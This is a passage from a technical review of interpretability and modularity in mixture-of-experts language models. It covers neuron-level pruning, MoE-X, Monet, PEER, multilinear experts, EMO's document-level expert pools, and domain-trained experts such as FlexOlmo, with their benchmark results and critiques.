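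To test whether a router could learn to choose better, they retrained only the last layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition problems at most of the attempt counts tested. Some errors therefore come from the choice of experts rather than from a lack of ability in the experts. However, the gap between the router's choice and the best sampled route on fragile tokens did not shrink in Qwen, so most of this gap may be impossible for any router to close.

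### Neurons that cut across experts

An expert may be too large a unit for these tests. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by their total contribution on chat, maths, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different domains.

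Many of the neurons that were important for only one domain were in a minority of experts, but those experts also contained neurons important for other domains. This helps explain why removing experts for the sake of one task harms performance on others so much. Zhou and colleagues removed individual neurons instead of whole experts. With a quarter of the neurons removed, the models kept 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance on average. On GLM-4.7-Flash, this method scored 2.9 points higher across eleven tasks than using Lasby and colleagues' score to choose whole experts to remove.

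*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of whether parts of a network are dedicated to one domain, though in a dense model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers removed the neurons that mattered most for tasks in one domain, then tested the model on tasks from that domain and others. Accuracy fell 2.6 to 12.9 times as much within the domain as outside it. The contrast was weaker when they removed more neurons, up to 5 per cent, because the additional ones were less specific to the domain. A network can therefore have parts that matter mainly for one kind of task without being divided into experts.

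## Language models with many small or sparse experts

A typical expert handles several unrelated topics, so removing it to target one topic tends to harm the model's performance on others. Some researchers have therefore designed models with units that each handle fewer topics, either by letting fewer neurons activate inside each expert or by giving each layer enough experts that each could specialize in one topic.

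*Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues, 2022), an early trial, replaced one block of a small image classifier with four or ten experts, two of which ran on each image. The original network classified 72.6 per cent of images correctly, and the mixtures between 70.8 and 73.1 per cent. Some experts specialised in flowers or animals, although nobody had assigned those images to them. When the experts replaced the first block, they divided the images mainly by colour, so that one received oranges, roses and apples, and another dolphins, sharks and mountains. The balancing rule that generally gave the best accuracy left only two to four experts in use, even when there were ten.

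### Fewer active neurons in each expert

A mixture layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are off. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show this by multiplying each expert's neurons $z_j$ by its router weight $g_j$ and joining them into one long vector:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j V_j z_j = \begin{bmatrix} V_1 & \cdots & V_N \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} g_1 z_1 \\ \vdots \\ g_N z_N \end{bmatrix}$$

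Here $V_j$ is the second matrix of expert *j*. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, the layer has 16,384 neurons, and if two experts run, at most 4,096 can be active. Yang and colleagues expected such layers to be easier to interpret, because a wide layer has room for a separate neuron for each concept and neurons interfere less when few are active. But with a common activation function, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts were active.

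Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in the experts, so that many neurons output exactly zero. Its router also favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Counting these neurons directly would mean running part of every expert, so the router estimates the number. For each coordinate *i* of the hidden state *x*, it treats an expert's weights as draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The inputs to the expert's neurons then follow a bell curve too, with

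$$\mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

and the expected number of active neurons is

$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)$$

where *D* is the number of neurons in the expert and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If $\mu_h/\sigma_h$ is −1.5 for one expert and −1 for another, the estimates are 137 and 325 active neurons out of 2,048, so the router prefers the first expert.

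This takes little compute because $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ depend only on the weights. One calculation serves a whole batch, and each token then needs two sums per expert. Across 5,000 sentences, the router's scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the true number of active neurons.

The router has no weights of its own, so training it changes the experts and pushes them towards sparser activity. With ReLU, about 313 neurons were active under an ordinary router and about 166 under the new one. The routing rule alone would favour an expert with no active neurons, but the prediction error and a load-balancing loss counteract this.

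### Chess as a test of interpretability

Yang and colleagues first tested MoE-X on chess, where the correct interpretation is known. They trained small models to predict the text of game records, then checked whether neurons tracked the position on the board. A position can be described by 768 yes-or-no facts, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The coverage score is the best F1 score that any single neuron achieves for a fact, averaged over all the facts. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only neurons that are right at least 95 per cent of the time when they signal a fact.

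| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The dense model, the ordinary mixture and the final MoE-X had the same number of active parameters, and their prediction losses were within 0.002 of each other, so MoE-X did not sacrifice accuracy here. But its lead in reconstruction depended on starting from a trained dense model. Yang and colleagues explain that each expert in this design trains on only a quarter of the tokens, so experts that start from scratch are undertrained. They do not report whether the ordinary mixture also started from a trained dense model.

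Most of the gain came from ReLU. Changing only the activation function raised the ordinary mixture's reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, while changing only the router raised it to 0.740. Coverage hardly changed in either case. ReLU lowered both scores in a dense model, so sparse activity doesn't always help.

The ordinary mixture's high coverage agrees with the single-neuron probe results in *The Expert Strikes Back*. It raises the same concern, because coverage counts only the best neuron for each fact, and the mixtures had four times as many neurons to choose from as the dense model. In a preliminary study, Yang and colleagues found that a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53, higher than any mixture in the table, though it ran twice as many neurons on each token. Width alone may explain much of the difference.

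### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text at two sizes. Their perplexities on one of the test collections were:

| Size | Dense | Ordinary mixture | MoE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22.83 | 18.36 | 19.42 |
| Medium | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |

MoE-X performed about as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Both beat the dense models, but they had about 50 per cent more active parameters.

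In the interpretability test, a language model described each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then used the description to judge which passages activated the neuron. The passages that did activate it were drawn equally from ten levels of activation, so a description had to fit weak responses as well as strong ones. The neurons with clear descriptions included ones for times of day, ordinal numbers and currency symbols.

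Descriptions of the small MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features on the small dense model. The medium MoE-X did better, but it was not compared with an autoencoder on a dense model of that size. One advantage of MoE-X is that its neurons are part of the model, whereas running the small dense model on the autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions raised its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60.

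### Building experts from shared halves

MoE-X has only eight experts, and its narrow units are the neurons inside them. A layer probably needs far more experts for whole experts to be narrow. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called PEER, whose layers each have around a million experts of one neuron each.

PEER finds the highest-scoring experts without scoring them all. It splits the hidden state in two and scores each half against its own set of 1,024 reference vectors. Each expert corresponds to a pair of vectors, one from each set, and its score is the sum of their scores. The best pairs must combine high-scoring vectors from both sets, so a router that keeps the top 16 vectors from each set has to rank only 256 pairs.

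The difficulty is that the experts need a lot of memory. In a model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers, a million such experts have 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Park and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion just for its experts.

Their own design, Monet, assembles experts from interchangeable parts. An expert's first matrix, $U_i$, reads the hidden state, and its second, $V_j$, writes the result. Leaving out constant terms, expert (*i*, *j*) computes

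$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. With 512 choices for each matrix, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons, so the weights per layer are:

| Design | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 262,144 × 2 × 16 × 2,048 | 17.2 billion |
| Shared halves | 512 × 2 × 16 × 2,048 | 33.6 million |

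The number of weights grows with the square root of the number of experts, so quadrupling the experts only doubles the weights. The shared matrices have as many weights as a dense layer with 8,192 neurons. But the experts are far from independent, since each one shares its first matrix with 511 others and its second matrix with another 511.

A router gives every first matrix a weight $p_i$ and every second matrix a weight $q_j$, most of them zero, and the weight of an expert is $p_i q_j$. The sum over all pairs then simplifies to

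$$y = \sum_j q_j V_j \Big(\sum_i p_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\Big)$$

so the model never has to compute the experts one by one. (Monet uses several sets of router weights at once and adds up the results.) To make this efficient on current processors, the model runs all 512 first matrices on every token and discards what the router did not choose. Monet therefore saves no arithmetic. The 1.4-billion model needs about 8 per cent more FLOPs than a comparable dense model.

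In a second version of Monet, each expert takes half of its neurons from one part and half from another. Park and colleagues trained both versions and dense models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, in per cent:

| Approximate size | Dense | Monet, first version | Monet, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 46.3 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
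| 4 billion | 52.0 | 50.3 | 51.1 |

The second version lowers accuracy by about one point. By comparison, passing the feed-forward outputs of Google's Gemma 2 2B through sparse autoencoders lowered its average score from 57.1 to 47.3.

### Removing knowledge by domain

Some of Monet's experts look very narrow. One responds to the names of US states and another to chemical compounds. One responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a different one responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian".

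To test whether knowledge is separable, Park and colleagues sorted the questions in MMLU into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if its average routing weight there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. They then deleted each domain's experts in turn and tested the model on all 14 domains. Averaging their results gives the following falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

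| Model | Units deleted | Target domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | About 2.2% of experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | The most active expert | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense | About 6% of neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The damage from deletion was by far the most selective in Monet, and this test addresses whether the deleted experts are dedicated to one domain, which many removal studies leave open. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other models. No OLMoE expert met the twofold criterion, so the researchers deleted the most active one for each domain, which may well serve every domain. In the dense model, they deleted a larger share of the units.

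The 1.4-billion-parameter Monet model also scored low on MMLU before the deletions, at about 35 per cent where guessing gives 25, so a fall of 2.7 points is about a quarter of its margin over guessing. The effect varied considerably by domain. Deleting chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 points, while deleting a larger number of law experts lowered the law score by only 0.8.

The results for programming languages are stronger. Park and colleagues trained a Monet model on code, deleted the experts for one of six languages at a time, and measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The share fell by 9 to 31 percentage points in the language whose experts were deleted and by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points in the others. Without its Python experts, the model continued one Python exercise with a C-style program and another with a shell script.

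They also deleted experts whose routing weights correlated with toxic text. Before any deletions, the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 93 per cent of a set of provocative prompts. Deleting 4.1 per cent of the experts reduced this to 77 per cent and left the benchmark average unchanged. Deleting 14.4 per cent reduced it to 56 per cent and lowered the benchmark average by 1.1 points.

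Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found Monet harder to interpret than a dense model. In their chess test, Monet's two versions had coverage scores of 0.312 and 0.283, PEER scored 0.323, and the dense model scored 0.356. They suggest that the paired routing prevents experts from working independently. Monet's lower scores may also come from testing neurons, whereas Park and colleagues deleted experts. In Monet's first version, each neuron belongs to 512 experts, so it may well respond to many things even if each expert has a narrow role. Park and colleagues have not measured how accurately people or language models can describe Monet's experts, which they list as an open question.

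Such layers can also be awkward to train. *Research Log*, an informal account of experiments with Monet and PEER, reports that both handled attention sinks poorly. These are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Adding a small dense network beside the experts helped but made the model somewhat harder to interpret.

### Experts made from shared patterns

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, let experts share weights more freely. Each expert is a single matrix $W_n$ instead of a two-layer network, and the layer's output is

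$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n x$$

The weights $a_n$ come from a variant of softmax that can output exact zeros. There is no top-k cut-off, so the output has no jumps, and training needed no load-balancing loss.

Storing *N* matrices that turn *I* numbers into *O* numbers takes *NIO* parameters. One version of the design builds them all from *R* shared patterns:

$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{rn}\,v_r u_r^{\top}$$

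Pattern *r* measures the input along the direction $u_r$ and writes the result along $v_r$, and $c_{rn}$ is how strongly expert *n* uses it. The layer then needs only *R*(*N* + *I* + *O*) parameters. For example, 256 experts with inputs and outputs of 768 numbers would need 151 million parameters if stored separately, but about 918,000 if built from 512 patterns. Each further expert adds 512 parameters instead of 589,824. Substituting the patterns into the first formula gives

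$$y = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u_r \cdot x)\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_{rn}\,a_n\Big) v_r$$

so the model measures the input along each pattern once, however many experts use it.

In the main tests, Oldfield and colleagues added such a layer to an existing vision model and trained it to classify photographs. With 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, but with 256, many experts each handled a single class or a group of related ones. Interventions also showed that the experts' effects became more specific to particular classes as the number of experts grew.

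The evidence is thinner for language models. Oldfield and colleagues trained models with up to 100 million parameters and report performance comparable to dense models of the same size. Their examples of specialisation include one expert that responds to compound adjectives and another that responds to equality operators in code, but a few chosen examples can't show how narrow a typical expert is.

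A 2025 follow-up by Oldfield and others, *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, applies the idea to dense models after training. It replaces a feed-forward layer with a "mixture of decoders", a set of tens of thousands of linear experts trained to reproduce the original layer's output, few of which are active at a time. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the mixture reproduced the output more accurately than equally sparse transcoders.

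### Does legible routing need too many experts?

*RouterInterp* objects that interpretable routing requires more experts than is compute-optimal. The paper directs this at Yang and colleagues, but their MoE-X has only eight experts, so the objection fits PEER and Monet better. *RouterInterp* agrees that routing becomes clearer with a very large number of experts.

The scaling laws only partly support the objection. When memory is plentiful, they limit how small the experts should be but not how many there should be. Tian, Chen and colleagues found that the best granularity was about 12, where higher values mean smaller experts. On the same scale, Monet's experts have a granularity of 256, and PEER's would have 4,096 in a model with a hidden state of the same size.

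Those laws describe experts with separate weights, so they apply less directly to Monet. Its clearer drawback is that it runs all of its weights on every token and so loses the gain from sparse computation. After training on 100 billion tokens, OLMoE scored 50.2 on the benchmarks that Park and colleagues used, while the better of the Monet models with a similar active size scored 47.8. OLMoE stores almost five times as many parameters and trained on different data, so this gap only roughly indicates the loss.

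An ordinary router also needs a lot of computation when there are many experts. Scoring 262,144 experts from a hidden state of 2,048 numbers takes 537 million multiplications per token, 16 times the number of weights in Monet's expert layer. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Adserà) proposes compressing the hidden state to a few numbers before scoring the experts. With 64 numbers, the same router would need about 17 million multiplications. Very small experts would still use processors inefficiently.

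Developers are already moving towards more experts, with 896 in each layer of Kimi K3. This weakens the part of the objection about the number of experts. But these experts are still large, each with about 500 times as many parameters as one of Monet's, and 896 is still small compared with the number of concepts in text. *RouterInterp* used a dictionary of 131,072 concept features for gpt-oss-20b. Dividing these evenly would give each of the model's 32 experts 4,096 features. With 896 experts, each would still have about 146. Experts in the newest models may be narrower than those researchers have studied, but they probably don't have a single topic each.

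No one has tested these designs at the size of the leading models in use. The largest MoE-X had 555 million active parameters, and the largest Monet had 4.1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 390 times as large as that Monet and was trained on 330 times as many tokens. ReLU experts would be the easiest of these ideas to try in a large model, because they don't require changing the router or the number of experts.

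## Training experts to work as separable modules

Developers can try to make each group of experts handle one domain, rather than making each expert narrow. If one group handled medicine and another handled code, people could tell which part of the model was active without a description of every expert, and a hospital could run the medical group alone. Ordinary training rarely produces such groups. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a test that removed six families of experts from an ordinary mixture. Only the Arabic family was a robust module. For the other five, the result depended on the choice of text, measure or statistical threshold.

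### One pool of experts per document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture to form such groups without specifying what the groups should be. Documents usually keep to one subject, and their method relies on this. During training, the router must pick experts for all of a document's tokens from the same pool, but different documents can use different pools.

To pick the pool, the layer averages the router's probabilities $p_t$ over all *T* tokens of the document and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages:

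$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

It then sets each token's probabilities outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and runs the token's *k* best experts as usual. Suppose a layer has five experts, *k* = 2 and *d* = 3, and a document has three tokens:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
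| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Token 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The pool consists of experts 1, 2 and 3. An ordinary router would send token 2 to experts 2 and 4, but expert 4 is outside the pool, so token 2 uses experts 2 and 3. Their weights are 0.40/0.65 = 0.62 and 0.15/0.65 = 0.23. Training then adapts expert 3, rather than expert 4, to this document, which should make the same pool a better choice for similar documents.

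The pool size, *d*, controls how strict the rule is. If *d* equals *k*, every token in the document uses the same experts, and if *d* covers all the experts, the model is an ordinary mixture. Wang, Bhagia and Min first tried a fixed pool of 32 experts out of 128. That model scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6 per cent with all of them, so it had adapted to one pool size. When they instead drew a random pool size for each document, from 8 up to all the routed experts, the model scored 37.0 per cent with 32 experts and 38.1 per cent with all of them.

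When the load-balancing penalty covers only a few documents at a time, it pushes tokens toward experts outside their document's pool, and in early runs this made training unstable. The researchers therefore counted tokens over many documents, as Qiu and colleagues had recommended. Each document can then use only its own pool, as long as the documents together use all the experts.

### What the constraint costs the full model

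To measure the effect, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and an ordinary mixture with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. Both models have 14 billion total parameters and 1 billion active ones, with one shared and 127 routed experts per layer. These are their scores with all experts available:

| Test | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
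| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO trails the ordinary mixture on four of the five rows, although the researchers report that it matches. It trailed on the same four when they trained both designs on 130 billion tokens, so the constraint probably does reduce performance slightly. The largest relative loss is on GSM8K, where EMO solves about a seventh fewer problems.

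### Running the model on a subset of its experts

For each subject, such as physics or law, the researchers ran sample questions through the model and ranked the experts in each layer by average router probability. They kept the highest-ranked experts and deleted the rest. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth. The ordinary mixture lost about 10 points with a quarter and about 15 with an eighth. On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave it at about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

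Keeping an eighth of the experts leaves 16 per layer and reduces the model from 14 billion parameters to roughly 2 billion. The table gives EMO's scores in more detail. The last column is for an ordinary mixture that used the pool rule only during the final 50 billion tokens of training.

| Experts kept | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Converted mixture, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
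| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

When run with only a quarter of its experts, the converted mixture lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 10 for the ordinary mixture. Developers may be able to make an existing model more modular with about 5 per cent more training, though training a modular model from scratch works better.

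The written answers to maths problems also differ. In one problem, Harry slept nine hours and James slept two thirds of that, and the task is to find how much longer Harry slept. With eight experts per layer, the ordinary mixture kept repeating the number 2005, while EMO worked out the correct answer, 3. On other problems, EMO's small subsets wrote coherent sentences but got the answer wrong.

The performance of a subset of EMO's experts depends on which experts are kept. Random subsets soon fell to chance as they shrank, whereas subsets chosen by router probability did about as well as those chosen by a more elaborate pruning method. One sample prompt with a few solved examples was enough to choose a good subset.

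In the runs on 130 billion tokens, a 32-expert subset of EMO also did at least as well as a 32-expert mixture trained from scratch, except on "other", MMLU's category for miscellaneous subjects. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it isn't a single domain. They take the poor result as a sign that EMO's abilities are localised, which is plausible because a mixed set of questions needs experts from many groups.

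These tests show that a subset of experts can handle its subject without the others, but not that the model needs that subset to handle the subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min do not report how the maths subset does on history, or how the rest of the model does on maths once that subset is removed. They suggest that a service for children could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content. This would work only if the remaining experts couldn't handle those topics, and checking that would require testing the model with those experts removed.

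### Topics in place of parts of speech

To see what the groups had in common, the researchers sorted the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities, and a language model labelled the clusters. The ordinary mixture's clusters had labels such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered over many of them. EMO's clusters had labels such as health and wellness, US politics and elections, and film and music reviews, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same cluster. Ai2, the institute that developed the model, gives the example of a health article in its announcement, *EMO* (2026). Nearly every token goes to the health cluster in EMO, while in the ordinary mixture its top cluster is possessives and definite articles.

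Some of this follows from the training rule, which makes the tokens of each document share experts. The rule does not require different documents on the same subject to share experts. The researchers tested whether they do, using 20 million web pages that an existing dataset sorts into 24 domains. They averaged the router's output for each domain and measured the cosine similarity between these averages. Similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs of domains in the ordinary mixture and mostly below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. In EMO, related domains were more alike than unrelated ones. The early layers of both models showed little division by domain.

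The ordinary mixture apparently also balanced its load over many documents, so full-batch balancing alone did not produce groups of experts that can run separately.

### An earlier attempt without labels

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had also tried to make modules emerge from unlabelled text. They replaced the usual balancing penalty with one based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread:

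$$L = -H(m) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} H(m \mid x)$$

$H(m)$ is the entropy of the experts' overall use in a batch *X* of tokens, and $H(m \mid x)$ is the entropy of the router's probabilities for one token. Minimising *L* spreads the batch over all the experts but concentrates the router's probabilities for each token on a few of them.

Shen and colleagues trained ModuleFormer further on Python code, with a second penalty that concentrated the load on fewer experts. They could then delete 40 to 50 per cent of its parameters without lowering its score on HumanEval, but they did not prune an ordinary mixture for comparison. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than ordinary mixtures and got much worse with fewer than 40 per cent of its experts.

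This may be because nothing in the formula for the penalty, *L*, concerns documents. Suppose a router with four experts sends all punctuation to one, nouns to another, verbs to a third and everything else to the last, and each kind makes up a quarter of the tokens. The experts are used equally overall and every choice is certain, so *L* is as low as it can be, even though almost any document would need all four experts. EMO's rule adds the document-level condition that the penalty lacks.

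### Experts trained on assigned domains

Developers can also decide in advance what each expert will learn. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B and trained one on maths, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the feed-forward layers of the copies and the original model as four experts, averaged all the other weights, and trained the combined model on all the data. This model averaged 47.9 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data.

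This last stage weakened the link between what the experts were trained on and when the router used them. Without load balancing, the router hardly used the code expert and relied on the maths expert for most tasks. With balancing, the code expert became the main one for both code and maths. The label "code" is therefore accurate about the expert's training but misleading about when it runs.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) kept the domains further apart, so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each owner starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private text. The owner also trains the new expert's row in the router, starting from an average embedding of the documents (a vector that summarises their content). Anyone can then combine the experts and their rows without further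 training. The largest version has one public expert and seven others, for domains such as news, maths and Reddit posts.

Because all the shared weights stay frozen, the news articles affect only the news expert and its row in the router. Deleting both removes the articles' influence, whatever the expert does internally. No test on EMO can guarantee this, because every document it trained on could change the attention layers and the shared expert. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and performed about the same on unrelated tasks. Routing also mostly followed the labels, although the public expert was active on many kinds of text.

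Training experts separately has drawbacks. A four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks, while an ordinary mixture trained on all the data together averaged 51.5, though with twice the compute. With equal compute and half the data, the ordinary mixture averaged 46.3. The specialists also depend on the public expert. After further training on code alone, a copy of the public model fell from 57.0 to 30.0 on MMLU.

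Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a finished 7-billion-parameter model, one at a time. Adding the safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and left the maths score almost unchanged (56.5 before and 56.2 after). The complete model averaged 49.1, against 50.5 for retraining on everything from an earlier stage, but its chat score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7.

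Two details make the experts' labels less reliable. Freezing the shared layers throughout gave poor results, so Morrison and colleagues let each expert's training change those layers during reinforcement learning and averaged the versions afterwards. Deleting the maths expert would therefore leave some effect of the maths training in the attention layers. The labels also depend on how accurately the training data was sorted. Adding only the maths expert raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5, perhaps because its training data also included general instructions.

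Wang, Bhagia and Min give further reasons to avoid assigned domains. Someone has to label the training data, many texts fit several domains or none, and a user with a new kind of task may not know which experts to keep. EMO avoids these problems, but people or language models name its groups afterwards by looking at examples, whereas the name of a FlexOlmo expert comes from how it was trained.

### Comparing removal with never training on the data

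If deleting a module removes a capability, the remaining model should resemble one that never trained on the relevant data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a design with no learned router. Each layer has a large feed-forward network that is always active and a small module for each restricted subject. Labels on the data determine which module trains. For example, text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only part of the time.

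Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. In a test on children's stories, a model scored 0.95 on certain topics when its modules for them were switched on, and separate models trained on those topics scored 0.96. When the module for one topic was off, the model scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for models that had never seen such stories. Those two lower scores are still well above zero because children's stories have a lot in common.

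In a larger model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, removing a module also worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training data. This held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Further training on about half a million tokens of a removed subject restored about as little knowledge of it as the same training did in models that had never seen the data. This is much stronger evidence of isolation than good performance from a subset of experts. The same comparison for EMO would show whether its health experts hold most of the model's knowledge of health.

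### What a separable module explains

If a module works alone, its capability can be isolated, but the module may still be as hard to understand as any other network. EMO's 16-expert subset for maths is still a language model with roughly 2 billion parameters. Each expert takes the whole hidden state as input, so attributing its output to parts of that input is no easier than before. Every subset also keeps the attention layers, which are no more modular than in other models.

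Knowing which expert is active still leaves much unknown about what the model is doing. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the most important neurons for two domains would overlap if the domains differed only in how much they used each expert. The actual overlap was well below the calculated one in all 24 combinations of model and number of neurons they tested, so different domains rely on largely different neurons inside the experts they share. These models were ordinary mixtures. EMO's experts may be more uniform, but checking that would require looking inside them.

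EMO's modular structure makes some analyses smaller. An analyst studying how it does arithmetic could work on the maths subset of experts and check the findings in the full model. If the subset has 16 experts per layer and eight run on each token, a layer has about 13,000 possible sets of active experts, compared with more than a trillion in the full model.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also propose using routing to monitor a model. If it answered a maths question mainly with creative-writing experts, someone could investigate. They have not tested this method, and it would catch only errors that change the apparent topic. A wrong answer about a drug dose would probably use the same health experts as a right one.

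Grouping experts by topic could even make their internal workings harder to read. *RouterInterp* argues that concepts interfere less when an expert handles topics that rarely occur together. EMO's rule instead gathers concepts that occur in the same document into a small pool, where they may overlap more. This overlap might also contribute to EMO's slightly lower scores. Applying *RouterInterp*'s measurement to EMO and its ordinary counterpart would test part of this account. If EMO's experts are more coherent, the concept features that predict their selection should fall into fewer groups by meaning than the roughly 11 found in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Single-neuron probes on both models could then show whether that coherence comes with more polysemantic neurons.
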